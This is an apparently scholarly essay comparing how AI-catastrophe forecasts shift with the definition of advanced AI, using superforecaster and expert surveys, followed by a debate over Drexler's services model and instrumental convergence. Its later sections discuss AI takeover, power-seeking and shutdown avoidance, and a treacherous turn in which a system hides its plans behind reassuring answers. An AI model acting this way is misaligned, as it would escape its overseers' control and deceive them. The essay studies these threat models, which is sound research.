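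Carlsmith's report had already warned that merging premises has a risk: an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true. In his exchange with Soares, he gave the example of someone who wins the lottery and, shortly afterwards, is struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. He said that anyone estimating the chance of this should consider the events separately. He thought his own argument needed at least three steps: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. He would add a separate premise for any single factor, such as a very fast takeoff, that would make several premises more likely together.

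Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" to be more likely than A or B alone. In one experiment, 68% of subjects made this mistake about a prediction that President Reagan would do two particular things. An author who opens with superintelligence risks the same mistake, because the definition combines superhuman science, strategy, persuasion and much else in one step. A reader may find a single vivid system easier to believe in than the list of abilities it needs.

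Carlsmith's appendix contains a small example of merging done by hand. When he dropped the premise about incentives, he lowered the alignment premise from 40% to 35%. He explained that unsafe systems are less likely to look attractive to deploy if nobody has strong reasons to build them. The translation formula recovers the judgement he left unstated. He thought strong incentives were 80% likely, so

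$$0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times x = 0.35$$

and x, his probability for the alignment premise without strong incentives, is 15%.

The short version counts some catastrophes that the six-premise version excludes, so its total should be at least as high, but it is 4.6% and the six-premise total is 5.1%. Carlsmith rounded both to 5%, and half a point is trivial compared with his other uncertainties, but the gap shows that even a careful author's numbers shift a little when he regroups his premises. The comparison is only weak evidence against the multiple-stage worry, because he said he was already used to thinking in six steps.

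Kaufman defends the method more broadly. Yudkowsky had criticised him for using it to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he saw no other serious route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He admitted that his first attempt had so many catch-all categories that failure for "other reasons" came to 75%. He also pointed out that businesses use the same method to estimate what share of people will become customers, and he thinks it works much better for them than a single guess would. He gives no figures, but he is right that two disputed examples can't show whether the method usually helps.

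Soares doesn't think shortening the argument is enough. He also recommends writing the case for survival as a list of things that must all go right, and then reconciling the probabilities from the two arguments. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. At probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, these give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the idea helpful but objected that this figure leaves out other ways people might survive, such as succeeding with less than 20 years to prepare.

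### The four openings compared

For each definition, the last column of the table gives the later step whose probability increases most compared with an argument that opens with a less demanding system.

| Opening system | What the first step already contains | What a later step must add | Which conditional step grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS system | Superhuman skill at some tasks that bring power, planning, and an understanding of power | Incentives to build it, harmful aims, and a way to get from a few skills to lasting control | Alignment, because the system can recognise reasons to seek power |
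| AGI or HLMI | Human-level or better performance at most or all tasks, and on some definitions low cost | Goals and planning, and often a bridging step to superintelligence | Disempowerment, especially if the definition requires AI to be doing most work already |
| Transformative AI | A change in society on the scale of the industrial revolution, which on the rough definition includes any takeover | The kind of system that causes the change, and its aims | No particular step, because this depends on the kind of system |
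| Superintelligence | Performance far above human level in virtually every domain, including strategy | Goals, and access to the world outside its computer | Disempowerment, and also alignment if the system can deceive its testers |

An argument with a smaller first probability isn't necessarily more cautious, because the same definition can make a later step much likelier.

### Restating an estimate

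Suppose someone publishes an 80% probability that human-level AI arrives by 2070, and a 12.5% risk of catastrophe by that year if it does. A reader wants to know what these estimates imply about superintelligence.

1. Use the same date, the same kind of catastrophe and the same meaning of "arrives" for both systems. If one argument ends in extinction and the other in loss of control, the reader first has to estimate how often the second leads to the first.
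2. Multiply the published figures to recover the total: 80% × 12.5% = 10%.
3. Estimate how likely the new system is if the old one arrives. At 50%, superintelligence has a probability of 40%. If the two kinds don't nest, the reader also has to consider futures that contain the new system without the old one, and the risk in those.
4. Decide how much of the total belongs to futures with the new system. The forecaster would say 8 of the 10 points.
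5. Divide that share by the new system's probability: 8% ÷ 40% = 20%.

The fourth step requires judging how much of the risk comes from scenarios in which superintelligence is present. Published estimates rarely include this judgement, and the answer depends heavily on it. If those scenarios made up only 5 of the 10 percentage points of risk, the risk given superintelligence would be 12.5%, no higher than the risk given human-level AI. If they made up all 10, it would be 25%.

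The order of events matters too. Weaker AI systems might take control and then build a superintelligence. That future contains both a catastrophe and a superintelligence, but the superintelligence didn't cause the catastrophe. The reader has to decide whether to count that future and apply the same rule when estimating the probability that superintelligence arrives.

To convert an estimate that starts from superintelligence into one that starts from human-level AI, the reader also needs the probability of human-level AI and the risk in futures where AI development stops at that level. In the forecaster's figures, 40 of 100 futures have only human-level AI and carry a 5% risk, which adds 2 percentage points to the 8 from superintelligence. Dividing the total risk of 10% by the 80% probability of human-level AI again gives 12.5%.

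The ceiling applies even when the fourth step is too uncertain for an exact answer. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's original total of about 5% for a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070, and gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by then. For that reader, the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070 if superintelligence does arrive by then can't exceed 5 in 30, or about 17%. A reader who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly cause one by 2070 has to raise the 5% or lower the 30%.

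## Do forecasters' numbers move as the logic says they should?

Under the rule for nested systems, a consistent forecaster should give a more demanding kind of AI a lower probability of arriving. In most cases, they should also give it a higher risk of catastrophe if it does arrive, up to a ceiling.

Testing this requires the same people to give forecasts for more than one kind of system, because people who forecast different kinds may also disagree about AI itself. A few groups gave such forecasts in 2022 and 2023. AI has changed a lot since then, so their answers are now better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of when any of these systems will arrive.

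### Superforecasters on APS systems and AGI

The best test comes from Good Judgment, a company that works with "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The Future Fund started the project, and Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, took over the funding when FTX collapsed.

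In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment counted as AI experts, reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave probabilities for his six premises. They worked alone at first. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters could add theirs. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

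| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
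| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six (overall estimate) | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters also answered four questions about AGI. They gave it a 12% chance of existing by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it will have driven humanity extinct or drastically curtailed its potential by 2200. These questions closely follow the Future Fund's contest, including its definition of AGI as cheap AI that can replace human labour or AI that powers a comparable transformation.

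The superforecasters' estimates of likelihood and risk both differ in the expected direction. They thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070, which makes sense if the definition of APS is less demanding. Dividing their 1% total risk by their 80% probability of APS systems gives a risk of about 1.3% given APS systems, well below the 6% they gave for AGI.

But the risk rises by more than a change of definition allows. Even if every catastrophe in the 1% happened in a future with AGI by 2070, the risk given AGI would be 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Multiplying the AGI answers shows the same excess:

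$$0.4 \times 0.06 = 0.024$$

The AGI questions therefore imply a 2.4% chance of catastrophe, compared with 1% through the six premises.

The two totals cover different events, so the superforecasters didn't necessarily contradict themselves. Carlsmith's six premises must all come true by 2070, while the AGI question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe. The AGI question also covers any loss of control, whereas Carlsmith's premises cover only catastrophes in which deployed systems seek power in unintended ways.

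The endpoints also differ. The superforecasters gave 40% to Carlsmith's separate last premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, so more than half of their probability for disempowerment doesn't count toward their probability of catastrophe. The AGI question is directly about extinction or drastically curtailed potential, and a forecaster who answers it may not consider whether life under AI rule could go well.

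All these differences could make the AGI total larger. Another difference makes it smaller, because the AGI total leaves out any catastrophe that APS systems cause in a future without AGI by 2070. Good Judgment could have isolated the effect of the definition by also asking how likely Carlsmith's catastrophe is by 2070 if AGI exists by then. Without that answer, the project shows that the numbers moved in the right direction but not whether they moved by the right amount.

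The 1% is also less reliable than it looks. Carlsmith points out that multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the six premises gives only about 0.2%. The two figures can differ even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One gives 60% and 10%, another gives 10% and 60%, and the third gives 10% for both. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 6%, 6% and 1%, so the median result is 6%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

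Some individual answers were inconsistent, however. One AI expert gave six probabilities that multiply to about 0.4%, but gave 15% for all six together. The expert may have thought that multiplying so many steps made the result too low, as the multiple-stage fallacy warns, or may have included catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

### Is a gap of 40 points too large?

Carlsmith says in a footnote that forecasts of 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI are technically compatible because the thresholds differ. He leaves open whether that difference justifies so large a gap.

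The superforecasters' AGI forecast gives a reason for doubt. They put AGI by 2100 at 60%, 20 points below their figure for APS systems by 2070. Taken at face value, these figures imply at least a 20% chance that people can build APS systems by 2070 but still don't have AGI by 2100. In that case, people would go three decades without turning machines with superhuman skills into cheap replacements for most human labour.

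That could happen. Robots might stay expensive, governments might ban the systems, or the machines might be superhuman only at something like hacking, which doesn't help much with care work or construction. But those futures would have to be fairly likely to explain the forecasts. The other explanation is that some superforecasters had a weak system in mind when they answered the APS question, perhaps one only slightly beyond the AI of 2023.

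The rest of their answers fit that explanation but don't confirm it. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the first four premises gives a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 14%. The estimates differ much more at the next step, where the chance of permanent disempowerment falls to about 0.5% for the superforecasters and 5.4% for Carlsmith. Someone who pictured a system that barely qualified would answer this way, since it might do a lot of damage without being able to take over. But so would someone who pictured a powerful system and expected governments to respond well after the first disaster.

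One of the AI experts gave two sets of forecasts, one for each of two meanings of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged them in the public spreadsheet because they were distorting the median. That was reasonable for a summary, but it hides the only comparison in the spreadsheet where the same forecaster changed nothing except the definition.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' lower total. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their track record as a guide to questions with such distant dates. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth premise, which he considers largely a matter of ethics.

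### One definition, answers from 10% to over 99%

All the superforecasters could read the same definition of an APS system, but working alone, they gave probabilities from 5% to about 92% for such systems by 2070. Nine of the 21 gave 80% or more, and five gave 20% or less.

Carlsmith had already seen a similar spread among the people Open Philanthropy asked to review his draft. He published their comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and added two more reviews in 2022 and 2023. The last column below divides each reviewer's total by their probability for APS systems.

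| Reviewer | APS systems by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Implied risk given APS systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
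| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% | over 90% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Second anonymous reviewer | over 99% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The highest estimate for APS systems is uncertain because Carlsmith couldn't tell whether the reviewer meant over 99% or over 0.99%. Soares was thinking of his "Scary systems", which are more capable than APS systems.

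If the reviewers had agreed about the future and differed only in how strictly they read "APS system", the stricter readers would have a low figure in the second column and a high one in the last. Wallace and the software engineer seem to fit this pattern closely. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, but Wallace puts the chance of APS systems at 10% and the engineer puts it at 90%.

Their reasons show that they disagree about more than the term. Wallace suspects that people will need to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system, so he expects such systems to come later and thinks alignment will probably be manageable by then. The engineer thinks alignment will probably be hard but expects early accidents to prompt corrections before anything does a trillion dollars of damage.

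The other reviewers don't follow the pattern either. Soares and Kokotajlo have high figures in both columns, while Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel have low ones. Differences in how worried people are about AI seem to hide any effect the definition has, and twelve people are too few to measure that effect.

The reviewers' comments are better evidence of how they read the term. Garfinkel wanted a clearer account of planning, Lifland of strategic awareness, and Thorstad of both. The second anonymous reviewer was hesitant about the whole definition, so that reviewer's figure of over 99%, if that is what the reviewer meant, may reflect a very undemanding reading of it.

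In a discussion in the LessWrong copy of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel and Carlsmith discover that they mean different things by "planning". Their example is AlphaGo, which can either search, simulating how the game might continue before it moves, or let a neural network choose the move in a single pass. Garfinkel thinks that AlphaGo plans in the strict sense only when it searches, because searching for longer can improve its decisions without further training.

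Carlsmith uses the word "plan" more loosely. For him, a system plans if something like simulation happens inside it and helps determine its output, which a network could in principle do in a single pass. Garfinkel thinks this is conceivable, but only for a network with a huge number of layers.

More systems count as planners on Carlsmith's reading, so his timeline premise is easier to satisfy. This may partly explain why Garfinkel's 30% is lower than Carlsmith's 65%. But Carlsmith's summary of the review lists longer timelines as a separate objection, and the exchange doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

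In the same discussion, Kokotajlo gave APS systems a 50% chance by 2030, and Carlsmith gave them 20%. They traced much of this difference to how much computation training would require. Kokotajlo thought there was at least an 80% chance that a trillion times more computation would be enough for transformative AI, whereas Carlsmith put it at 65%. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who accepted his 80% should give at least 40% to a millionfold increase being enough, and Carlsmith gave that about 25%. This is a different sort of disagreement, mostly about the world, and a more precise definition of an APS system wouldn't settle it.

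### Transformative AI and AGI at Samotsvety

In 2022, the 11 forecasters in the Samotsvety group answered questions about three kinds of AI system. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81% and the chance of AGI, as the Future Fund defined it, at 73%.

This small gap may come from how the questions were framed rather than from the concepts. The question about transformative AI excluded futures in which an earlier catastrophe prevents it, and the AGI question did not. If such a catastrophe had a 10% chance, including those futures would lower the 81% to 73%. The Future Fund's broad definition also made the two concepts similar.

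The group also gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, setting aside catastrophes before APS systems exist. It gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. The group didn't give a probability for AGI by 2070, but it should lie between their 32% for the next 20 years and their 73% for 2100. Multiplying 38% by each of those figures gives a 12% to 28% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and an existential catastrophe from AI occurs. The 25% falls within that range, but so would many other answers.

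### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered more concepts. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares their forecasts with answers from a survey that many of them filled in afterwards.

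In the tournament, "advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date for this was 2060. In the later survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, on the Future Fund's definition, and a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

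The same population thought a machine was about as likely as not to pass the four tests by 2060, but thought it unlikely that cheap AI could replace human labour by 2070. The second probability should be lower, because a system could pass all four tests and still be too expensive or unreliable to replace workers. However, the survey offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no discussion, so part of the drop may come from less careful answers.

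The survey's forecasts contain one clear error. The survey also asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. By the survey's definition, transformative AI by 2070 would make the answer yes, so the growth forecast should be at least as high as the transformative AI forecast. Yet superforecasters gave 3% for growth by 2100 and 3.8% for transformative AI by 2070, and AI specialists gave 5% and 15%. Asking about "transformative AI" instead of economic growth seems to have tripled the specialists' answer, even though the growth question allowed 30 more years.

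Hadshar reports another inconsistency. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. The two extra years can't explain much of that difference. Perhaps some people judged the statement using a looser idea of AGI than the survey's definition.

The superforecasters did better on a question about extinction. Their median for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.225% in the survey, and it rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI arrives by 2070. Both figures are for the same event and deadline, so this comparison is cleaner than Good Judgment's. With a 13% chance of AGI, the risk could rise to at most 0.225 ÷ 0.13, or about 1.7%, and 1% is below that limit. The superforecasters therefore left some risk for futures where AGI comes after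 2070 or never comes, as they should.

### Every task and every job

AI Impacts, a research group, found an even larger effect of wording among machine-learning researchers. In the 2017 survey that Carlsmith cited, the two medians for HLMI by 2066 were above 30% and above 50%, but the same researchers gave full automation of labour by that year only a 3% or 10% chance. Even the lower HLMI figure is three times the higher figure for full automation.

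This gap is hard to justify, because HLMI already covers every task, and jobs consist of tasks. Perhaps the researchers thought of benchmarks and demonstrations when they read "task", and of real colleagues and employers when they read "labour". Carlsmith called their answers notably inconsistent and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight. Lifland, who collected Samotsvety's forecasts, gives surveys of this kind little weight, partly because the answers to these two questions were so far apart.

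Taking the first step of an argument from a survey is risky because the probability can depend heavily on how the survey describes the achievement. An author could cite the same researchers for a 50% chance of HLMI or a 3% chance of the full automation of labour, though the two are nearly the same achievement.

### The same definition in different hands

Several groups answered questions based on the Future Fund's definition of AGI, so their answers show how much forecasts vary when the questions have nearly the same wording.

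| Group | AGI by about 2043 | AGI by 2070 | AGI by 2100 | Catastrophe given AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | 20% | not given | 60% | 15% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 32% | not asked | 73% | 38% (any existential catastrophe from AI) |
| Persuasion tournament's superforecasters, 2022–23 | not asked | 13% | not asked | 1% (extinction by 2100) |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters, 2023 | 12% | 40% | 60% | 6% (by 2200) |

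The tournament's superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and Good Judgment's gave 40%. The ratio between those two figures is larger than the ratio between Good Judgment's own figures for APS systems and AGI. The tournament's survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many people may have answered before using ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November. Good Judgment's superforecasters had until May and could discuss the question. Whatever the reason for the difference, a reader who compared the tournament's figure for AGI with Good Judgment's figure for APS systems would find a gap of 67 points and might wrongly attribute all of it to the definitions.

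The last column varies even more, though its entries don't cover quite the same events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* allows a closer comparison. In that project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the question of AI risk together. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups were forecasting the same outcome by the same date, so the choice of opening system can't explain the more than 150-fold difference.

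### The dates in 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus has questions on a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. Only the stronger form includes general robotic ability. In October 2022 the median dates were 2028 for the weaker form and 2040 for the stronger. In its list of AGI questions, Metaculus (July 2026) gives 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

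The date for the weaker form has hardly moved in almost four years, while the date for the stronger form is now about eight years earlier, so the gap between them has shrunk from about twelve years to four. An author who switched from the weaker form to the stronger in 2022 had to allow for far more delay than one who switches now, even though the questions have the same names. Readers therefore can't adjust every forecast for the choice of definition by the same number of years.

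The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different standard for AGI in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

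These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts give that an 80% chance, so their 2050 date implies a probability of roughly 40% by 2050, not 50%. Metaculus's October 2032 date comes from different people and uses a different definition. The panel's definition requires more breadth and skill in office work, while Metaculus's also requires robotics, so a system could meet either one without meeting the other. The two dates alone don't show how much of the 18-year gap comes from the definitions.

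The panel's superforecasters also gave 2028 as their median date for AI to beat the superforecasters' own benchmark on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. That is 19 years before their median date for AGI, a much broader achievement. Good Judgment objects that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of those forecasts differs greatly from the full report, so the 2028 date needs some caution. Forecasting helps with strategy, one of the skills that could qualify a system as APS long before it met the panel's standard for AGI.

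## Which objections depend on whether the system is an agent?

An agent chooses its actions because it expects them to promote some objective. Three common objections to arguments for AI catastrophe depend on whether the systems are agents. One is that people could automate advanced work without building agents. Another is that AI agents wouldn't necessarily seek dangerous amounts of power. The third is that AI could cause a catastrophe even if the only agents involved were the people using it. The table shows where each objection applies.

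| Opening system | People could do without agents | Agents might not seek dangerous power | Catastrophe might not need AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS system | Incentives premise | Alignment premise and the premise about high-impact power-seeking | No premise is false, but the total leaves out some catastrophes |
| AGI or HLMI | An unstated step from ability to goals | Usually part of a single conditional estimate | Depends on whether the later steps cover only loss of control |
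| Transformative AI | An unstated step about the kind of system | Matters only for catastrophes in which AI takes control | Doesn't apply if the later steps cover every kind of AI catastrophe |
| Superintelligence | An unstated step, or the first step if "intelligence" means skill at steering events | The step from having goals to seeking control | The total leaves out catastrophes that people cause with weaker tools |

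### Services instead of agents

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that people could automate practically all valuable work without building a general-purpose agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, advanced AI is a growing collection of systems that each perform some task. Developing AI is one of those tasks, so the collection can supply new services as people need them.

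One of Drexler's examples is a superhuman translator, which would need to know a great deal about the world to understand what it was translating. But its task is only to turn one text into another, and that task ends when the translation is finished. Drexler thought that nearly all practical tasks were limited in scope and duration like this. He also drew on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, arguing that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, people can apply superhuman ability to small goals for which extra power is useless.

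In Carlsmith's argument, Drexler's objection applies to the incentives premise, because people might be able to build APS systems but have little reason to. A reader who agrees with Drexler can lower that premise's probability and recalculate the total. Eleven reviewers of Carlsmith's draft estimated this probability. Their median was 80%, the same as Carlsmith's estimate, and the lowest was David Thorstad's 20%. Using 20% instead of 80%, with Carlsmith's other estimates unchanged, reduces his total from about 5% to 1.3%.

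An argument that opens with AGI has no such premise to adjust. Beckstead's definition of AGI allows a different program for each job, so a large enough collection of services would qualify. Drexler's objection then affects only Beckstead's 15% probability of catastrophe given AGI. Services that manage companies would have to make plans, so Drexler's supporters would also have to change the objection and say that those plans serve limited objectives. In Hadshar's argument, by contrast, the objection applies to the first step, which already includes goal-directedness.

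Many of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that agents will dominate come from an unpublished list by Ben Garfinkel. One is that planning and strategic awareness might give an AI system moral status, which could make some developers reluctant to build APS systems. In his review of Carlsmith's draft, Garfinkel asked what difference modular systems might make and was wary of relying on the notion of an AI's "objectives". Yet he gave the incentives premise 80%. He disagreed with Carlsmith much more about the alignment premise, giving it 15% where Carlsmith gave it 40%. Someone can expect people to build planners and still doubt that those planners will have dangerous objectives.

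Carlsmith replies that agents are useful, that training a general planner may be the most efficient way to automate many jobs, and that planning may develop without anyone intending it. He puts the most weight on usefulness, and quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who says that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good advice about which route to drive. Planning may help even a system that only answers questions, since it has to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. A system that helps with business or military strategy would be much less useful if it couldn't recognise sources of power.

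A general planner would be especially attractive for tasks with little training data, because building a separate service for each may be inefficient. Planning might also emerge without anyone intending it. Natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced successfully, and it eventually produced humans, who make plans. Separate services might also behave like an agent when they interact, even if nobody designed them to.

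Drexler rejects the idea that a group of AI systems must act as one agent. Some systems can propose plans while others criticise those plans, and systems can compete for work. But a group can pursue a goal despite rivalry within it, as a company tries to make a profit while its departments compete for money. Whether a group of AI systems acts as one agent therefore depends largely on how people connect them. Carlsmith thinks people could keep some tasks for themselves as a check on the systems, but he expects pressure to automate those tasks too as the systems get faster and people slow them down.

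In 2025 and 2026, AI companies put a lot of effort into products they call agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software. This supports Carlsmith's argument from usefulness, since customers evidently want systems that can act as well as advise. The same trend is weaker evidence against Drexler, because his model included agents that work on specific tasks. A programming agent that stops when the program works could be a planner by Carlsmith's definition and a bounded service by Drexler's. The two views would conflict if people gave such systems broader, more open-ended work, such as running a business for several years.

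### Agents that don't seek power

An APS system has strategic awareness by definition, so it can predict what power would bring it. But the definition doesn't include a motive to seek power, just as a security consultant can know how to rob a bank without wanting to do it.

The usual argument for such a motive is instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with almost any goal. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel divides Carlsmith's case for the alignment premise into two claims. The first is that engineers may find it hard to give an APS system roughly the right objectives, and the second is that a system with the wrong ones will probably rate power-seeking actions highly. He says the support for the second claim is essentially the traditional form of instrumental convergence, which holds that nearly all objectives that concern a rich enough model of the world are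 best served by seeking power in ways people didn't intend.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people use the term for claims of very different strengths:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
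- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks an argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but that the argument's defenders mostly support the weaker claims, Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Goal Realization therefore doesn't establish Goal Pursuit. Goal Pursuit doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. Most people want some money, but very few want permanent control over humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

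In Carlsmith's argument, this objection affects both the alignment premise and the premise that deployed systems will seek power. If most useful goals don't lead to dangerous power-seeking, systems that avoid it should be easier to build. Thorstad's estimates as a reviewer reflect this. He gave the alignment premise a probability of 0.1%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

#### The argument from misalignment

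One defence of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that AI agents will probably be misaligned, and that misaligned agents will seek power. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal but doesn't threaten anyone. The argument works only if agents give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighs this harm.

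Thorstad thinks the known cases of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization fall well short of that. Many involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. He argues that more capable systems, trained on a much wider range of situations, are less likely to misunderstand what people want.

He tried a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on OpenAI's GPT-4o. He told the model to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

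This is good evidence against the old worry that a machine would take an instruction literally because it couldn't understand what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do, since a system can give the right answer without caring about it. A system planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would give the same reassuring answer. Thorstad accepts that a system that wanted to disempower people would have reason to hide its plans.

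#### The argument from theorems

Other defenders have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. The best-known results come from Alexander Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They consider an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. The agent's power in state *s* is roughly how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

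$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V* is the total the agent can collect by acting optimally from that state on. The discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent already has, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

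Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options tends to have more power. More exactly, if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, after relabelling the states, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give the first state more power as give the second more.

A simplified case shows why this discourages shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down forever or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. It is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two room states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent enters the room in the other four. If the room had nine states and all ten rewards were different, shutdown would be best in a tenth of the arrangements.

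Thorstad has three objections to using these results as an argument for catastrophe. First, the results are mostly about shutdown. They help explain why an agent already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why an agent would want to do that. An agent that wanted to save whales would also prefer to be in a good position to achieve its goals.

In his second objection, engineers replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 18 states and the room still has two, the best state is in Dreamland in 90% of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there, and engineers could remove the threat by telling them about it. A defender could say that a sensible agent would see that the harmless states are all much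 the same. But then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will do, and the original argument relied on that number too.

Thorstad's last objection is that counting possible goals doesn't show which goals an agent is likely to have. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. He would be a robber if the values he gives those outcomes were swapped, but that doesn't mean he was lucky not to become one. Training likewise favours some goals over others, so the agents that engineers build are not a random sample of possible agents.

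#### Replies to Thorstad

Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about what usually happens, so the possibility of an agent with no interest in power doesn't refute it. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders received rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps. The hiders also locked ramps away so the seekers couldn't use them. This supports Goal Pursuit in a simple game where nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour, but it isn't evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

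Carlsmith also replies to the point that people rarely seek great power. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because it takes too much work for too small a chance of success, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. People's restraint therefore depends partly on their circumstances. An AI that could gain power easily would have less reason to hold back, unless its values stopped it.

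Thorstad's bank example is about that sort of restraint, since he wouldn't rob the bank even if it were easy. The disagreement is therefore about whether training will give AI agents values that hold when power is easy to get. Thorstad can point to all the human morality in their training data. But the same data also contains many human goals, such as wealth, status and political success, for which power is useful, and people will want AI to help with many of them. The fact that training doesn't choose goals at random doesn't by itself favour either side.

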